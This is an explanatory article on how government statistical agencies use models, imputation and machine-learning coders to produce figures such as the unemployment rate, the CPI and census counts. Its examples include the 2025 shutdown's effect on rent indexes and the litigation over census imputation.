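# Labeling model-generated estimates in official government statistics and reports

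## Measured, imputed and modelled figures

Official statistics are figures that governments, or public bodies acting for them, publish under professional rules, such as the unemployment rate, the population of a town or the price of a basket of goods. Many depend partly or wholly on a model, though they are easy to mistake for counts. A model is a set of equations or a trained algorithm that estimates a value nobody collected. Statistical agencies use models to fill in answers that respondents left blank and to estimate conditions in districts where a survey reached only a handful of people. Labelling tells readers where an agency has done this. An agency can attach a flag, which is a short code beside a single value, or a label, which is a statement covering a whole table, dataset or publication.

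Statistical agencies have used models for a very long time, as Erman (2020) pointed out in *Why machine learning and what is its role*, writing as director of data science at Statistics Canada. The pressure to use more of them has grown because surveys are expensive, fewer people answer them, and users want figures sooner and for smaller places. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Official Statistics* (Johnson and Williams, 2026) argues that the US statistical system must therefore combine its surveys with commercial data and with administrative data, the records that public bodies keep for their own purposes. Combining sources usually requires a model.

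### From a questionnaire to the unemployment rate

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The monthly sample survey started in 1940 as an attempt to measure unemployment. According to the Census Bureau's design manual for the survey, *Current Population Survey* (2019), earlier efforts to count the unemployed had ranged from guesses to headcounts, and the Depression of the 1930s made the problem acute.

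The Census Bureau draws the sample at random from a master list of addresses and keeps about 60,000 eligible households in it. Interviewers visit or telephone, and one person generally answers for everyone in the home. Under the definition in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Employment Situation Report* guide, people count as unemployed if they had no work in the reference week, were available for work, and made specific efforts to find a job in the previous four weeks. People waiting for recall from a layoff do not need to have looked for work.

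Next the Census Bureau turns the interviews into microdata, a file with one record for each person. It removes identifying details, checks the records for completeness and consistency, and assigns a standard occupation and industry code to each job, as described in the *Current Population Survey* chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook. The codes do not change the headline unemployment rate, but they determine which workers are counted in the earnings figures for each occupation. In the third quarter of 2026, median weekly earnings were $1,232 for all occupations and $811 for service occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median usual weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*.

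Some respondents do not know an answer or refuse to give it. The Census Bureau fills these gaps by imputation, which means working out a missing value from other data. Its *Imputation of Unreported Data Items* describes three methods, including hot-deck imputation, which uses the answer of a similar respondent. Staff first sort the file by state and sampling area so that the answer comes from somewhere nearby. Blank answers are a modest problem in this survey compared with households that give no interview at all, which the bureau deals with through the weights.

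A weight is the number of people that one sampled person stands for. It starts as the inverse of the person's chance of selection, so somebody with a 1 in 2,500 chance stands for 2,500 people, which is about the average here. The Census Bureau then transfers the weights of households that gave no interview to households that did. This step is a small model, because it assumes that the two groups of households are similar. A further adjustment matches the sample's make-up by age, sex, race and ethnicity to independent population totals. Those totals are also estimates, which the Census Bureau makes by updating the last census with births, deaths and a figure for net migration.

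The rate is the weighted number of unemployed people divided by the weighted number in the labor force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then uses one more model to estimate and remove the swings in unemployment that holidays, weather and the school calendar cause every year. It re-estimates these swings at the end of each year and may revise up to five years of published figures.

The same news release includes a job count from a separate survey of employers, in which the model is easier to see. Because a firm that opened last month cannot yet be in the sample, the bureau measures the change in employment at continuing businesses and adds the output of a "birth–death model", which estimates the net jobs from firms opening and closing. Once a year it adjusts the series to match a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records.

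Other agencies follow much the same steps. *GSBPM version v5.2*, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's standard description of statistical production, runs from integrating the data through coding, validation, editing and imputation to weighting and adding up. Its editing step includes writing each new value back to the dataset and flagging it as changed. An agency that follows the standard therefore knows which values it imputed, even if it doesn't tell its readers.

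### A scale, and the errors along it

A measured value comes from asking, counting, observing or reading a record, and includes any error made in doing so. Measured and modelled are two ends of a scale, and the unemployment rate is close to the measured end but not fully measured. *Some Thoughts on Official Statistics and its Future*, a 2021 manuscript by a group of European and American statisticians, makes this point about surveys in general.

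*Some Thoughts on Official Statistics and its Future* describes how agencies impute missing answers, weight the responses with models of nonresponse, and then calibrate the weights, adjusting them until the sample reproduces totals from a census or register. Choosing the variables for these steps is also modelling, and the paper calls it "a hidden task". A label that reported only that a model was involved would apply to almost every published survey total. It is more useful to ask how far a figure would move if its model were wrong.

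Statisticians have a framework for what can go wrong along the way, which they call total survey error. It separates five sources:

- sampling error, from the chance of who lands in the sample
- coverage error, from people missing from the list that the agency samples from
- nonresponse error
- measurement error, such as a wrong or misremembered answer
- processing error, from mistakes in handling the data afterwards

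Allorant and Smith (2026) argue in *Algorithm-assisted inference and the future of official statistics* (Journal of Official Statistics) that machine learning adds no new category to the list. A job miscoded by an algorithm is a measurement error, just like one miscoded by a clerk. Auditing gets harder, however, because the algorithm's rules come from training data rather than from a statistician.

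Published margins of error cover little of the uncertainty that imputation and modelling introduce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that most sample surveys publish sampling error as their only measure of error, and that its employer survey is unusual in having tax records to check against. For the household survey, the Bureau lists errors in estimating missing values among the non-sampling errors and says the full extent of those errors is unknown.

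### Direct, model-assisted and model-based estimates

A direct estimate for a group or place uses only the survey answers collected from it, multiplied by their weights. Because the sample is drawn at random, the estimates from all the samples the agency could have drawn average out to the true value, as long as everybody had some chance of selection. But any single estimate is noisy, and severely so when the group is small.

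A model-based estimate relies on predictions, and its validity depends on the model being right. A model-assisted estimate uses predictions as well, then corrects them with a probability sample of measured values, that is, a sample in which every unit had a known chance of selection. The basic version is the difference estimator, which Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, write in this form for an average:

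estimate = (1/N) × [ sum over all N units of m(xₖ) + sum over the sample of wₖ × (yₖ − m(xₖ)) ]

Here m(xₖ) is the model's prediction for unit k from facts already on file, yₖ is the measured value and wₖ is the weight. The first sum is the predicted total for everyone, which is generally biased on its own. The second is the weighted total of the model's errors in the sample. Averaged over all possible samples, it equals the total error in the whole population, so adding it cancels the bias even if the model predicts poorly.

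Suppose an agency wants to estimate average weekly energy spending for 10,000 households. A model built on older records predicts a value for every household, and the predictions average $40. The agency also surveys 400 households drawn at random, each with a weight of 25, and their answers average $44. The model's predictions for those 400 households average $41, which is $3 too low.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
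|---|---|---|
| Direct | mean of the 400 answers | $44 |
| Model-assisted | 40 + 3 | $43 |
| Model-based | mean of the 10,000 predictions | $40 |

The direct estimate is a dollar higher than the model-assisted one because the sample, by chance, overrepresented households with higher predicted spending, and the model-assisted estimate corrects for this. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common model-based variant that keeps the measured answers and predicts only the remaining households. Here, that variant raises the average only from $40 to $40.12, because it corrects just 400 of the 10,000 households and the other 9,600 predictions stay too low.

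A good model makes the estimate more precise, because the sampling variance of the difference estimator depends only on the model's errors. If the standard deviation is $20 for household spending and $8 for the model's errors, the standard error falls from about $1 for the direct estimate to about 40 cents. A model that predicted $10 for every household would not help, but it would do no harm either. The sample would show that the prediction was $34 too low on average, and adding the $34 would give the direct estimate of $44.

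These guarantees have conditions. A web survey gives households without internet no chance of selection, and the correction cannot account for them. The agency must also check the model against answers it was not trained on, since a flexible algorithm can fit its training data so closely that its errors there are misleadingly small. Dagdoug and Haziza recommend cross-fitting, which means training the model on one part of the sample and computing its errors on another. Researchers who analyse predicted data use the same correction, which they call prediction-powered inference.

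A reader of the table needs to know which kind of number each one is, because the $43 is based on a random sample of measured answers, while the accuracy of the $40 depends on the model. The difference also matters in later analysis. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) shows that even highly accurate predictions do not guarantee valid conclusions when analysts treat them as data.

### Why statisticians kept models at a distance

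For most of the nineteenth century, statisticians accepted only complete counts as scientific. Anders Nicolai Kiær, who directed Norway's statistical institute, proposed using samples in the 1890s, and the International Statistical Institute accepted the idea in the 1920s. Agencies then came to defend their numbers on the basis of random sampling. Barragán and colleagues call inference from a known sampling design valid by construction. They add that inference from an assumed model is often more accurate but may be invalid if the assumption is wrong.

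Impartiality mattered as much as accuracy. "Modeling is somehow expressing an opinion on observations", according to *Some Thoughts on Official Statistics and its Future*, and official statisticians are not supposed to have opinions on matters such as unemployment. The paper also describes labor force estimates for Swiss districts in which one district, on the border with Liechtenstein, needed special treatment because so many of its residents work across the border. If nobody knows about such a peculiarity beforehand, the modelled figure may be far from the true one, which is one reason agencies have rarely published estimates of this type.

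The objection that models compromise impartiality would also apply to adjustments for nonresponse, which rely on assumptions about people who never answered. Model-assisted estimation let agencies use a model without making the figure depend on the model being right. Agencies relied more heavily on models only in particular circumstances. *Shifting paradigms in official statistics*, a paper from Statistics Netherlands, describes a gradual adoption of model-based methods and presents them as a viable alternative where information about the sampling design is missing.

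### Where machine learning enters

Allorant and Smith identify three points of entry: coding, the integration of new data sources, and estimation. The formula above still applies to estimation. A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, or a neural network can supply m(xₖ) in place of a linear regression, and the sample corrects its errors in the same way. The sample cannot do this where it is too small, as it often is for small districts.

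Coding is harder to handle because it happens earlier. When software reads a job description and assigns an occupation, its output replaces the measured value yₖ. The agency treats this value as correct, so the difference estimator cannot remove any misclassification. To find the error, the agency needs a validation sample of cases coded by both the software and an expert.

Some estimates come from new data sources. Researchers at the Dutch central bank used debit card payments to estimate household consumption weeks before the national accounts appeared, and Italy's statistical institute uses ship-tracking signals to count voyages. But card users are not a random sample of households, and the link between card payments and total spending can shift, for instance when people switch from cash to cards. Allorant and Smith conclude that validating such estimates once, at launch, is not enough,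 and that agencies must keep comparing them with survey or administrative figures as these arrive.

Machine learning can also affect a figure without supplying any of its values. At Statistics Spain, Barragán and colleagues trained a random forest on past corrections to a health survey to estimate how likely each new questionnaire was to contain an error in the respondent's social class. Clerks checked the likeliest cases first and made every correction themselves. Roughly the first half of the ranked questionnaires contained about 75% of the faulty ones. UNECE advises that agencies might need to prepare additional explanations for users of outputs that rely on machine learning, but it does not specify what those explanations should contain.

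## Filling gaps in collected data

Every large data collection has gaps. A tenant refuses to say how much the rent is, a shop stops stocking an item, or nobody answers the door. An agency can leave the gap empty, which affects every total and average calculated from the data, or it can impute a value. Both choices affect readers, and the US government shutdown of 2025 forced the Bureau of Labor Statistics to do both within a few weeks.

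### Donors, averages and old values

Suppose a rent survey covers six similar apartments in one neighborhood. Four tenants report rents of $900, $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200, and two do not answer. The agency knows the location and size of all six apartments and uses that information to put them in the same cell, a group of cases it treats as alike.

Cell-mean imputation gives both tenants who didn't answer the average of the four answers, $1,050. The overall average doesn't change, but the rents now look more alike than they are, because two of them are set exactly at the average.

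Hot-deck imputation copies the answer of one similar respondent, called the donor. The name comes from decks of punched cards, where a "hot" deck held the current survey and a "cold" deck held an older one. In the simplest version, a program reads through the file in order, stores the most recent answer in each cell, and uses it to fill any gap it reaches in that cell. The order of the file therefore matters, so the Census Bureau sorts its labor force file by geography first. Copying also always gives a possible value, whereas a cell mean for household size might be 2.4 people.

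Carry-forward imputation fills a gap with the last known value for the same apartment, without using values from its neighbors. The estimate therefore reflects features specific to that apartment, such as a view or an old lease. But the method assumes that nothing has changed, which is a weakness in a survey meant to measure change.

| Method | Values for the two gaps | Average of all six | Standard deviation |
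|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers only | none | $1,050 | $112 |
| Cell mean | $1,050 and $1,050 | $1,050 | $91 |
| Hot deck | $1,000 and $1,200 | $1,067 | $111 |
| Carry-forward | $980 and $1,240 | $1,070 | $122 |

The cell mean and the hot deck both rely on the assumption that, within a cell, whether a tenant answers has nothing to do with the rent. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random." If tenants with high rents in a cell refuse more often, both methods produce estimates that are too low. The agency can't detect this from the survey, because the answers that would show it are missing. Narrower cells make the assumption more believable, but they also contain fewer donors, and if they are narrow enough, some will have none. An agency therefore needs a fallback order, ideally settled before the gap appears.

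Imputed values also cause problems after publication. Analysts can usually identify them in microdata by their flags, but treating them as reported answers leads to match bias, a distortion that arises when the imputation cells don't account for the characteristic under study. It also makes estimates look more precise than they are, which multiple imputation tries to correct by filling each gap several times.

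### The fallback order in the Consumer Price Index

The Consumer Price Index tracks the average change in the prices US consumers pay for a fixed range of goods and services. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects roughly 100,000 prices for commodities and services and about 8,000 rents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index*. When a price is missing, the agency estimates how much it changed since the previous month and applies that change to the old price.

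The agency looks for that change in a set order:

1. **Home cell.** It uses prices collected for the same item in the same area, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation* (2025) page defines it. Northern Trust's *The Case of Missing Prices* gives the example of wheat bread, whose price would follow that of bread in general.
2. **Different cell.** If the home cell is empty, it uses the same item in other areas, or related items in the same area. This is the definition in Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025), an investment firm's chart of the agency's data.
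3. **Carry-forward.** If there is nothing comparable to draw on, it repeats the last price collected.

When the agency cannot get this month's price for a loaf that cost $4.00 last month, it enters an estimate. If other bread in the city rose 1%, it enters $4.04. If it collected no bread prices in that city and bread elsewhere rose 2%, it enters $4.08. If it has no current data to base an estimate on, it enters $4.00 again. The agency uses this order because of the purpose of the index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* page describes as observing or imputing prices in the current month, without looking to past trends or forecasts. Under that principle, another city's bread price this month is better evidence than the same shop's price last month.

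The agency moved down this list much more often during 2025. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported the figures up to August, and later figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026).

| Month | Different-cell share of imputed prices |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 9% |
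| July 2025 | 32% |
| August 2025 | 36% |
| November 2025 | 34% |
| December 2025 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 38% |

August's share was the highest in data going back to 2019. The share stayed between 37% and 40% from December 2025 to October 2026, so a level that first looked temporary is now normal for the index.

These are shares of the imputed prices, not of all prices. In iTiger's *Growing Concerns as U.S. CPI "Estimation Ratio" Surges to 36%*, Omair Sharif, the president of the forecasting firm Inflation Insights, estimated that about 19% of all prices were imputed, up from 5.1% at the end of 2022. If that figure and the 36% refer to the same prices, different-cell imputation supplied about 7% of all prices in August 2025. The 7% is only a rough guide, because Sharif inferred his figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' notices about reduced collection. The agency's published response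 rates can't be used to check his estimate, because the agency counts imputed prices in the percentage of its sample "used in estimation".

Reduced price collection is fairly clearly the cause of the increase. The agency suspended collection in some areas and cut the sample by 15% in the remaining 72, according to LiveSquawk's *Economists Eye Tariff-Driven Price Gains in July's US CPI Data*. A smaller sample leaves more home cells empty. Bank of America economists quoted by LiveSquawk did not think the cut warranted alarm about the inflation signal. That seems reasonable for the national index, where one city's unusual month mostly averages out. The risk is larger for a single city or a narrow item, because different-cell imputation assumes that local prices move with prices elsewhere.

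### October 2025: a month without rents

Congress had not approved funding for much of the federal government from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recalled some staff to finish the September CPI, but it collected no survey prices for October. Because the home cells and the different cells had no current prices, the system carried forward earlier prices for the entire survey.

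For most goods and services, this distorted the index for no more than a month. The agency copied September prices into October and then compared November prices with the copies, so the November figure included two months of price change and the index was back at its correct level.

Rents took until April, because the agency collects them differently. It divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year, so the homes due in October had last reported in April. The monthly rent index comes from the six-month change in one panel, which the agency converts to a monthly rate by taking the sixth root:

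October index = September index × (October rents ÷ April rents)^(1/6)

The agency carried the October panel's April rents forward, so the ratio of October to April rents was 1 and the rent index stayed at its September value of 438.212. If the panel's rents had risen 2.7% since April, for example, the index would have risen by about 0.44%.

Economists at the agency later calculated what other methods would have given. They tried four:

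- Backcasting assumes that rents in October rose at the rate the agency measured in November.
- Interpolation averages the September and November changes.
- Forecasting uses the average change in the April/October panel since April 2021.
- The categorical average randomly assigns each home a rise, a fall or no change, in line with past frequencies, and then applies the average size of such a change. The economists ran it with and without the agency's usual adjustment for the ageing of buildings.

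| Method | Rent index, October 2025 | Rise in October | 12-month change, March 2026 | Rent index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published (carry-forward) | 438.212 | 0% | 2.56% | 445.029 |
| Backcast | 439.275 | 0.24% | 2.81% | 445.101 |
| Interpolation | 439.361 | 0.26% | 2.83% | 445.063 |
| Forecast | 440.133 | 0.44% | 3.01% | 445.021 |
| Categorical average, no ageing adjustment | 440.353 | 0.49% | 3.06% | 445.050 |
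| Categorical average, ageing adjustment | 440.536 | 0.53% | 3.11% | 445.051 |

From November to March the agency had actual rents from the other five panels, so its monthly changes were sound. But it was adding them to a level that was too low, which made every 12-month rate in that period too low as well. In March 2026 the published 12-month rate for rent was 2.56%, against 2.81% to 3.11% under the alternatives. The rate for owners' equivalent rent, which estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, was 3.09%, against 3.37% to 3.69%. The two rent indexes make up about a third of the CPI by weight, so the carry-forward probably lowered the overall 12-month inflation rate by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points for about half a year.

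The gap closed in April 2026, when the agency surveyed the October panel again. The October rents are the numerator in the October calculation and the denominator in the April one, so they cancel when the two monthly changes are multiplied together, leaving the sixth root of April 2026 rents divided by April 2025 rents. Any guess for October would therefore have led to nearly the same April index. But closing the gap distorted the monthly change for April, when the published rent index rose 0.49%, compared with 0.26% under backcasting. Small differences remained because the agency had rotated homes in and out of the sample, adjusted for ageing and updated its weights.

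Nobody knows what October rents really were. The alternative estimates differ from each other about as much as the most cautious one differs from the published figure, but all of them show rents rising, as rents had for years.

### Why the agency kept its rule

The Bureau of Labor Statistics ruled out collecting October prices afterwards because its surveys do not rely on people's memory and it lacked the resources to collect two months of data in two weeks. It gave three reasons for keeping carry-forward. A last-minute change could have looked like unscientific manipulation of the data. The tested procedure was the only one its computer systems could run without further delay. A change that large would also have required public notice and a comment period.

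The agency's fear of looking manipulative was realistic. In August 2025, President Donald Trump had dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after accusing the agency of faking jobs data, an allegation LiveSquawk described as yet to be substantiated. The agency therefore had a strong interest in being able to say it followed its published handbook. It also released the November index within ten days of the original date.

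The case against the decision is that carry-forward is also a model, and a poor one here because it forecasts zero change. The agency acknowledged that zero change was unlikely and told users that the method tends to underestimate when prices are generally rising, so the direction of its error for October rents was predictable. The fallback order made sense for scattered gaps, where carry-forward is a rare last resort, but the agency had no separate rule for losing a whole month. Following a poorly suited rule avoids the appearance of discretion but does not make the figure more accurate.

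The agency also treated the missing month differently when it updated its seasonal factors the following February. It filled October with the geometric mean of the September and November index values, which is close to the interpolation method it had avoided for the index itself. By then it had more time, and the choice affected only the seasonal adjustment, but it weakens the idea that carry-forward was the only neutral option. It would be better to choose an emergency method before an interruption, publish it, and build it into the software. The agency's economists have since said that it may consider such a method for large interruptions.

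### Blank or estimate

The CPI tables did not show 438.212 for October. The agency issued no October news release, and its tables and online data service show a dash for most series, with the footnote "Data unavailable due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations". The exceptions are a few indexes based on non-survey sources, from which the agency could obtain most October data late.

The tables mark October as missing with a dash, yet the rent indexes from November until April contained an estimate for October. The footnote explains the dash, but a reader who wanted to know why rent inflation looked so low in March had to find the agency's separate question-and-answer page about the shutdown. The table of imputation sources also leaves out the estimate. It shows dashes for October 2025, when carry-forward filled in the whole survey, and reports carry-forward as 0% in every month from November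 2025 to October 2026.

The unemployment rate for October 2025 is missing entirely. Nobody interviewed households about that month's reference week, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics neither published a rate nor substituted another figure. It could leave the month blank because each month's unemployment rate depends mainly on that month's interviews. Each month's price index, however, is the previous month's level multiplied by the latest change, so the agency needed some value for October before it could publish November's index.

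Leaving a value blank also causes lasting problems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for August still carried a note about the missing October 2025 values almost a year later. The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026) explains that the agency could not publish a 12-month change for October 2026 for the overall CPI and most other series because it had no October 2025 value to compare with. The agency also calculated most 2025 annual averages from eleven months. Analysts who need an unbroken series will fill the gap themselves, and the agency offers a factsheet on how to do so. The result is many private versions of the estimate, and readers may have no way to tell which one they are looking at.

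Because of the shutdown, the agency also lost two months of the consumer spending data it uses to weight items in the CPI. It had months to decide how to fill this gap and used a quite different method, which Stockburger and Perrins (2026) describe in *Addressing missing consumer expenditure data due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations*. In the main survey, households report their spending over the past three months, so one third of September's spending normally comes from interviews in each of October, November and December. Because the October and November interviews were missing, the agency multiplied the remaining third by 3. For July and October, which had each lost one third of their reports, it multiplied by 3/2.

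Stockburger and Perrins tested this on complete data. If the same interviews had been missing in 2024, September's reported spending would have fallen by 66.5%, almost exactly the two thirds that the method assumes. They also removed October and November spending data from 2022 and 2023 and recalculated inflation from December 2023 to December 2025 using five methods of filling the gap. All five gave 2.8% a year after rounding, the same as the full data. A second survey, in which households keep spending diaries, was affected more. The agency doubled the weight of that survey's September and December diaries. In a test on 2024 data, this barely changed the typical category's average but raised the typical standard error by about 9%, because the estimates relied on fewer diaries.

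The agency asked two panels of outside experts for advice before choosing an approach. Both put timely publication first. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys* summary, the panel from the National Association for Business Economics wanted the agency to publish its methods well before the data, with a short summary and a technical account. The panel from the Committee on National Statistics asked how uncertain each approach was. It also urged the agency to change its systems so it could go back and fill in missing data, which it could not do with the October rents.

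### Imputed people in the census

If the Census Bureau believes that people live at an address but nobody responds, leaving the population count for that address blank has the same effect on the census total as recording the home as empty. The bureau uses count imputation to decide how many people to add. It uses characteristic imputation to fill in details such as age or race for people it has already counted, so characteristic imputation cannot change a state's population.

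Count imputation can shift political power between states, because a state's population determines its number of seats in the House of Representatives. In the 2000 census, imputation added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4% of the population. It raised North Carolina's count proportionally more than Utah's, which gave North Carolina a seat that Utah would otherwise have had, and Utah sued. The Census Bureau had used hot-deck imputation. For each address it could not resolve, it copied data from the nearest home of the same type that had also failed to mail back a form. This choice of donor makes sense because late or reluctant households may differ from those that reply promptly.

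In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), Utah argued before the Supreme Court that imputation was a form of sampling, which federal law bars for apportioning House seats. The majority disagreed because sampling means deliberately contacting only part of a population to draw conclusions about the whole, whereas the Census Bureau had tried to reach everybody and was inferring only the information it had failed to collect about a small part of the population.

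Utah also argued that the Constitution demands an "actual Enumeration". Five justices held that these words do not prescribe a particular counting method, and noted that the same clause lets Congress decide how to conduct the count. They read the framers as contrasting a real count with the rough bargaining that had set each state's seats before the first census. The majority approved the method on narrow grounds, citing the bureau's exhausted efforts to reach each household, the tiny share of people involved, the lower accuracy of leaving them out, and the small scope for manipulation. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, argued that an enumeration meant counting individuals and that the framers had chosen it because estimates invite political abuse. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have treated the method as prohibited sampling.

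That reasoning depends partly on the size of the imputed group, which helps explain why the 2020 census drew a new challenge. The pandemic disrupted the count, and the bureau's follow-up survey found 10.9 million "whole-person imputations", or 3.4% of the population. That figure is not comparable with the 2000 figure of 1.2 million, because it includes many people the bureau knew existed, for instance from a neighbor's report of the household's size, but knew nothing else about.

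Two Florida Republican groups sued in September 2025, and Representative Byron Donalds joined them later. They argued that Florida would have gained a House seat without such heavy use of imputation, and asked the court to order a corrected count. On July 7, 2026, three judges in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the case, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce*, for the second time. They ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing (the legal right to sue over an injury that a court can remedy) and had missed the four-year deadline.

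The decision on standing depended partly on the statistics. Imputed people made up 3.6% of Florida's count, against 3.4% nationally, so removing them would have left Florida worse off relative to other states. The judges also noticed that the complaint relied heavily on a Census Bureau report about characteristic imputation, which has no effect on population totals. They doubted that a recount could now find 18.8 million people whom the bureau had supposedly missed in 2020. They described imputation as a last resort, used after administrative records, further visits and questions to neighbors or landlords had failed. This order of fallbacks is much like the one for prices, except that the final step adds people to the count.

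The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asked the justices to affirm the dismissal and cited *Utah v. Evans* (2002) as having already found limited imputation constitutional. A group of Florida students and a retirees' organization, with funding from the National Redistricting Foundation, also asked the Court to affirm, according to the foundation's statement *NRF-Supported Voters Call on SCOTUS to Reject Conservative Legal Effort* (Pedroso, 2026). The clerk then distributed the papers for the justices' conference of November 13, 2026, according to the docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026). The government framed the appeal as a question of standing and lateness, and a decision on those grounds would leave open whether the bureau's use of imputation in 2020 stayed within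 the limits of *Utah v. Evans*.

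## Coding survey answers and records with machine learning

Coding turns an answer that someone gave in their own words into a category that an agency can count, whereas imputation supplies an answer that nobody gave. Before an agency can publish the number of book-keepers, for example, it has to assign one occupation code to a person who writes "I do the books for a garage". Agencies also code descriptions of businesses, product names on shop receipts and causes of death on death certificates.

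The U.S. Census Bureau sorts jobs into 569 occupations, and the Spanish list of economic activities has 664 classes. Barragán and colleagues point out that assigning the right class is hard even for experts, because the boundaries between classes are subtle and many descriptions are incomplete or ambiguous.

### From words to a code

Until 2012, clerks reviewed every job and business description in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large, continuous household survey. They reviewed over 2 million written answers a year, according to Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*. The bureau then introduced software that matched words and phrases against a dictionary built from the clerks' past decisions. When several codes matched, the software used logistic regression to estimate the probability of each and chose the most likely.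 It sent a case to clerks if the probability for either the occupation or the industry fell below roughly 0.9, and about 70% of cases still went to them.

Coders based on machine learning do not need a dictionary, because they learn from examples:

1. Experts assign codes to a large set of real answers.
2. Staff train a model on most of these cases and hold back the rest.
3. For each new answer, the model gives every possible code a score between 0 and 1.
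4. If the top score passes a threshold, the software assigns that code. Otherwise a person decides.
5. Staff run the model on the cases they held back, to see how often the codes above the threshold are right.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, built a prototype of this kind and compared it with its existing matching tool. The ONS Data Science Campus's *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)* gives the results for a threshold of 0.6. For the census figures, the team had about half a million expert-coded records and held back 75,000 for the final check.

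| Answers | Tool | Coded automatically | Accuracy of those codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, occupation | Matching tool | 62% | 86% |
| Census, occupation | Machine learning | 73% | 95% |
| Labour Force Survey, occupation | Matching tool | 59% | 84% |
| Labour Force Survey, occupation | Machine learning | 70% | 96% |
| Census, industry | Matching tool | 57% | 92% |
| Census, industry | Machine learning | 76% | 92% |

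Without a threshold, the model gave the right occupation code for 84% of all census answers. Of the codes above the threshold, 95% were right, which implies that only about 54% of the codes below it were right. The threshold therefore worked as intended, sending the doubtful cases to people.

A lower threshold saves more clerical work but lets through more mistakes. Users can set the threshold in CodIA, a tool for coding business activities that Statistics Spain put on its website in January 2025. When it had to give a single answer, CodIA was right 69% of the time, and 53% of the time on a harder test set that also included queries users had emailed to the agency. With a very low threshold, it works as an assistant, listing about eight candidate codes on average, and the list includes the right one about 85% of the time.

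CodIA also shows that a coding model can be small. Barragán and colleagues chose a simple text classifier that a laptop can train in under ten minutes, partly because most descriptions are one to ten words long. Adding training examples written by a language model raised its accuracy on the harder test set from 41% to 53%.

### Coders based on language models

In late 2025, the Census Bureau began using a language model to code industry and occupation answers in the American Community Survey. The model is built on Llama, an openly available model from Meta, and staff trained it on answers that clerks had coded in 2024. It predicts industry and occupation together, so naming a hospital as the employer makes a health care occupation more likely. It can choose only codes from the official lists.

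The bureau found that a threshold of 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6%, which is also the most it allows its clerks.

| Coded without a clerk | Old coder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation | 43% | 68% |
| Both | 28% | 52% |

Clerks now receive about 500,000 fewer cases a year, but the new coder takes around six hours to run, up from 20 minutes for the old one.

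A model and a group of clerks can have the same error rate but affect the statistics differently. Different clerks make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. A model tends to treat the same phrase the same way every time, so its mistakes can be concentrated in one occupation. The model may also have learned some of its mistakes from the clerks. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a human label as a measurement with its own errors, which come from ambiguous cases, labellers' individual habits and lapses of attention.

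Models can also compare well with human coders because people make errors. In Zambia, interviewers assign codes in the field. Rossow et al. (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, 1,059 answers from the country's 2023 Labour Force Survey and compared both sets of codes with those of officials at the statistics agency's headquarters. The model did better than the interviewers on most digits of the codes, and the researchers estimated that using it could save the agency up to 130 working days a year. According to the research organisation IGC, the model did better on every digit of the industry code, but its advantage was uneven for occupation. In a later version, Rossow et al. (2025) first search the official lists for plausible codes and let the model choose only among those.

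The gains are smaller where the existing tools are good. In ONS Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI*, a language model's industry codes agreed with those of human coders only marginally more often than a logistic regression's did. GPT-4 Turbo and other models of that period are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably do better. But no model can recover a detail that the respondent left out, such as whether a "school" is a primary school, which affects the code.

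The Office for National Statistics (ONS) is testing a tool that uses a language model to code answers during an online labour force survey. According to *Survey Assist*, a public record of the project, the model reads each answer, asks a follow-up question if the answer is too vague, and then assigns the code. The record lists the tool as not yet deployed, and the first version assigns only industry codes. *SOCbot* (2026), a working paper from a British survey research programme, reports that a language model coding occupations during the interview was about as reliable as trained human coders.

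### Why test scores do not carry over

Coding models often do much worse on new material than in testing. The Census Bureau and outside researchers measured this drop by linking people's answers in the 2019 American Community Survey to their 2018 tax returns. Beckhusen, Bryant and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database*, trained BERT, an earlier language model, to choose among 565 occupation codes. The model's codes matched the expert codes for 81% of people when it was given their survey answers and for 42% when it was given what the same people had written on their tax forms.

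The tax form has one small box for occupation, while the survey also asks about duties, the employer and the kind of business. Only about half of the paired answers were similar in meaning. Some people will also have changed jobs between the tax form and the survey, so the 42% makes the model look somewhat worse at coding the tax forms than it was.

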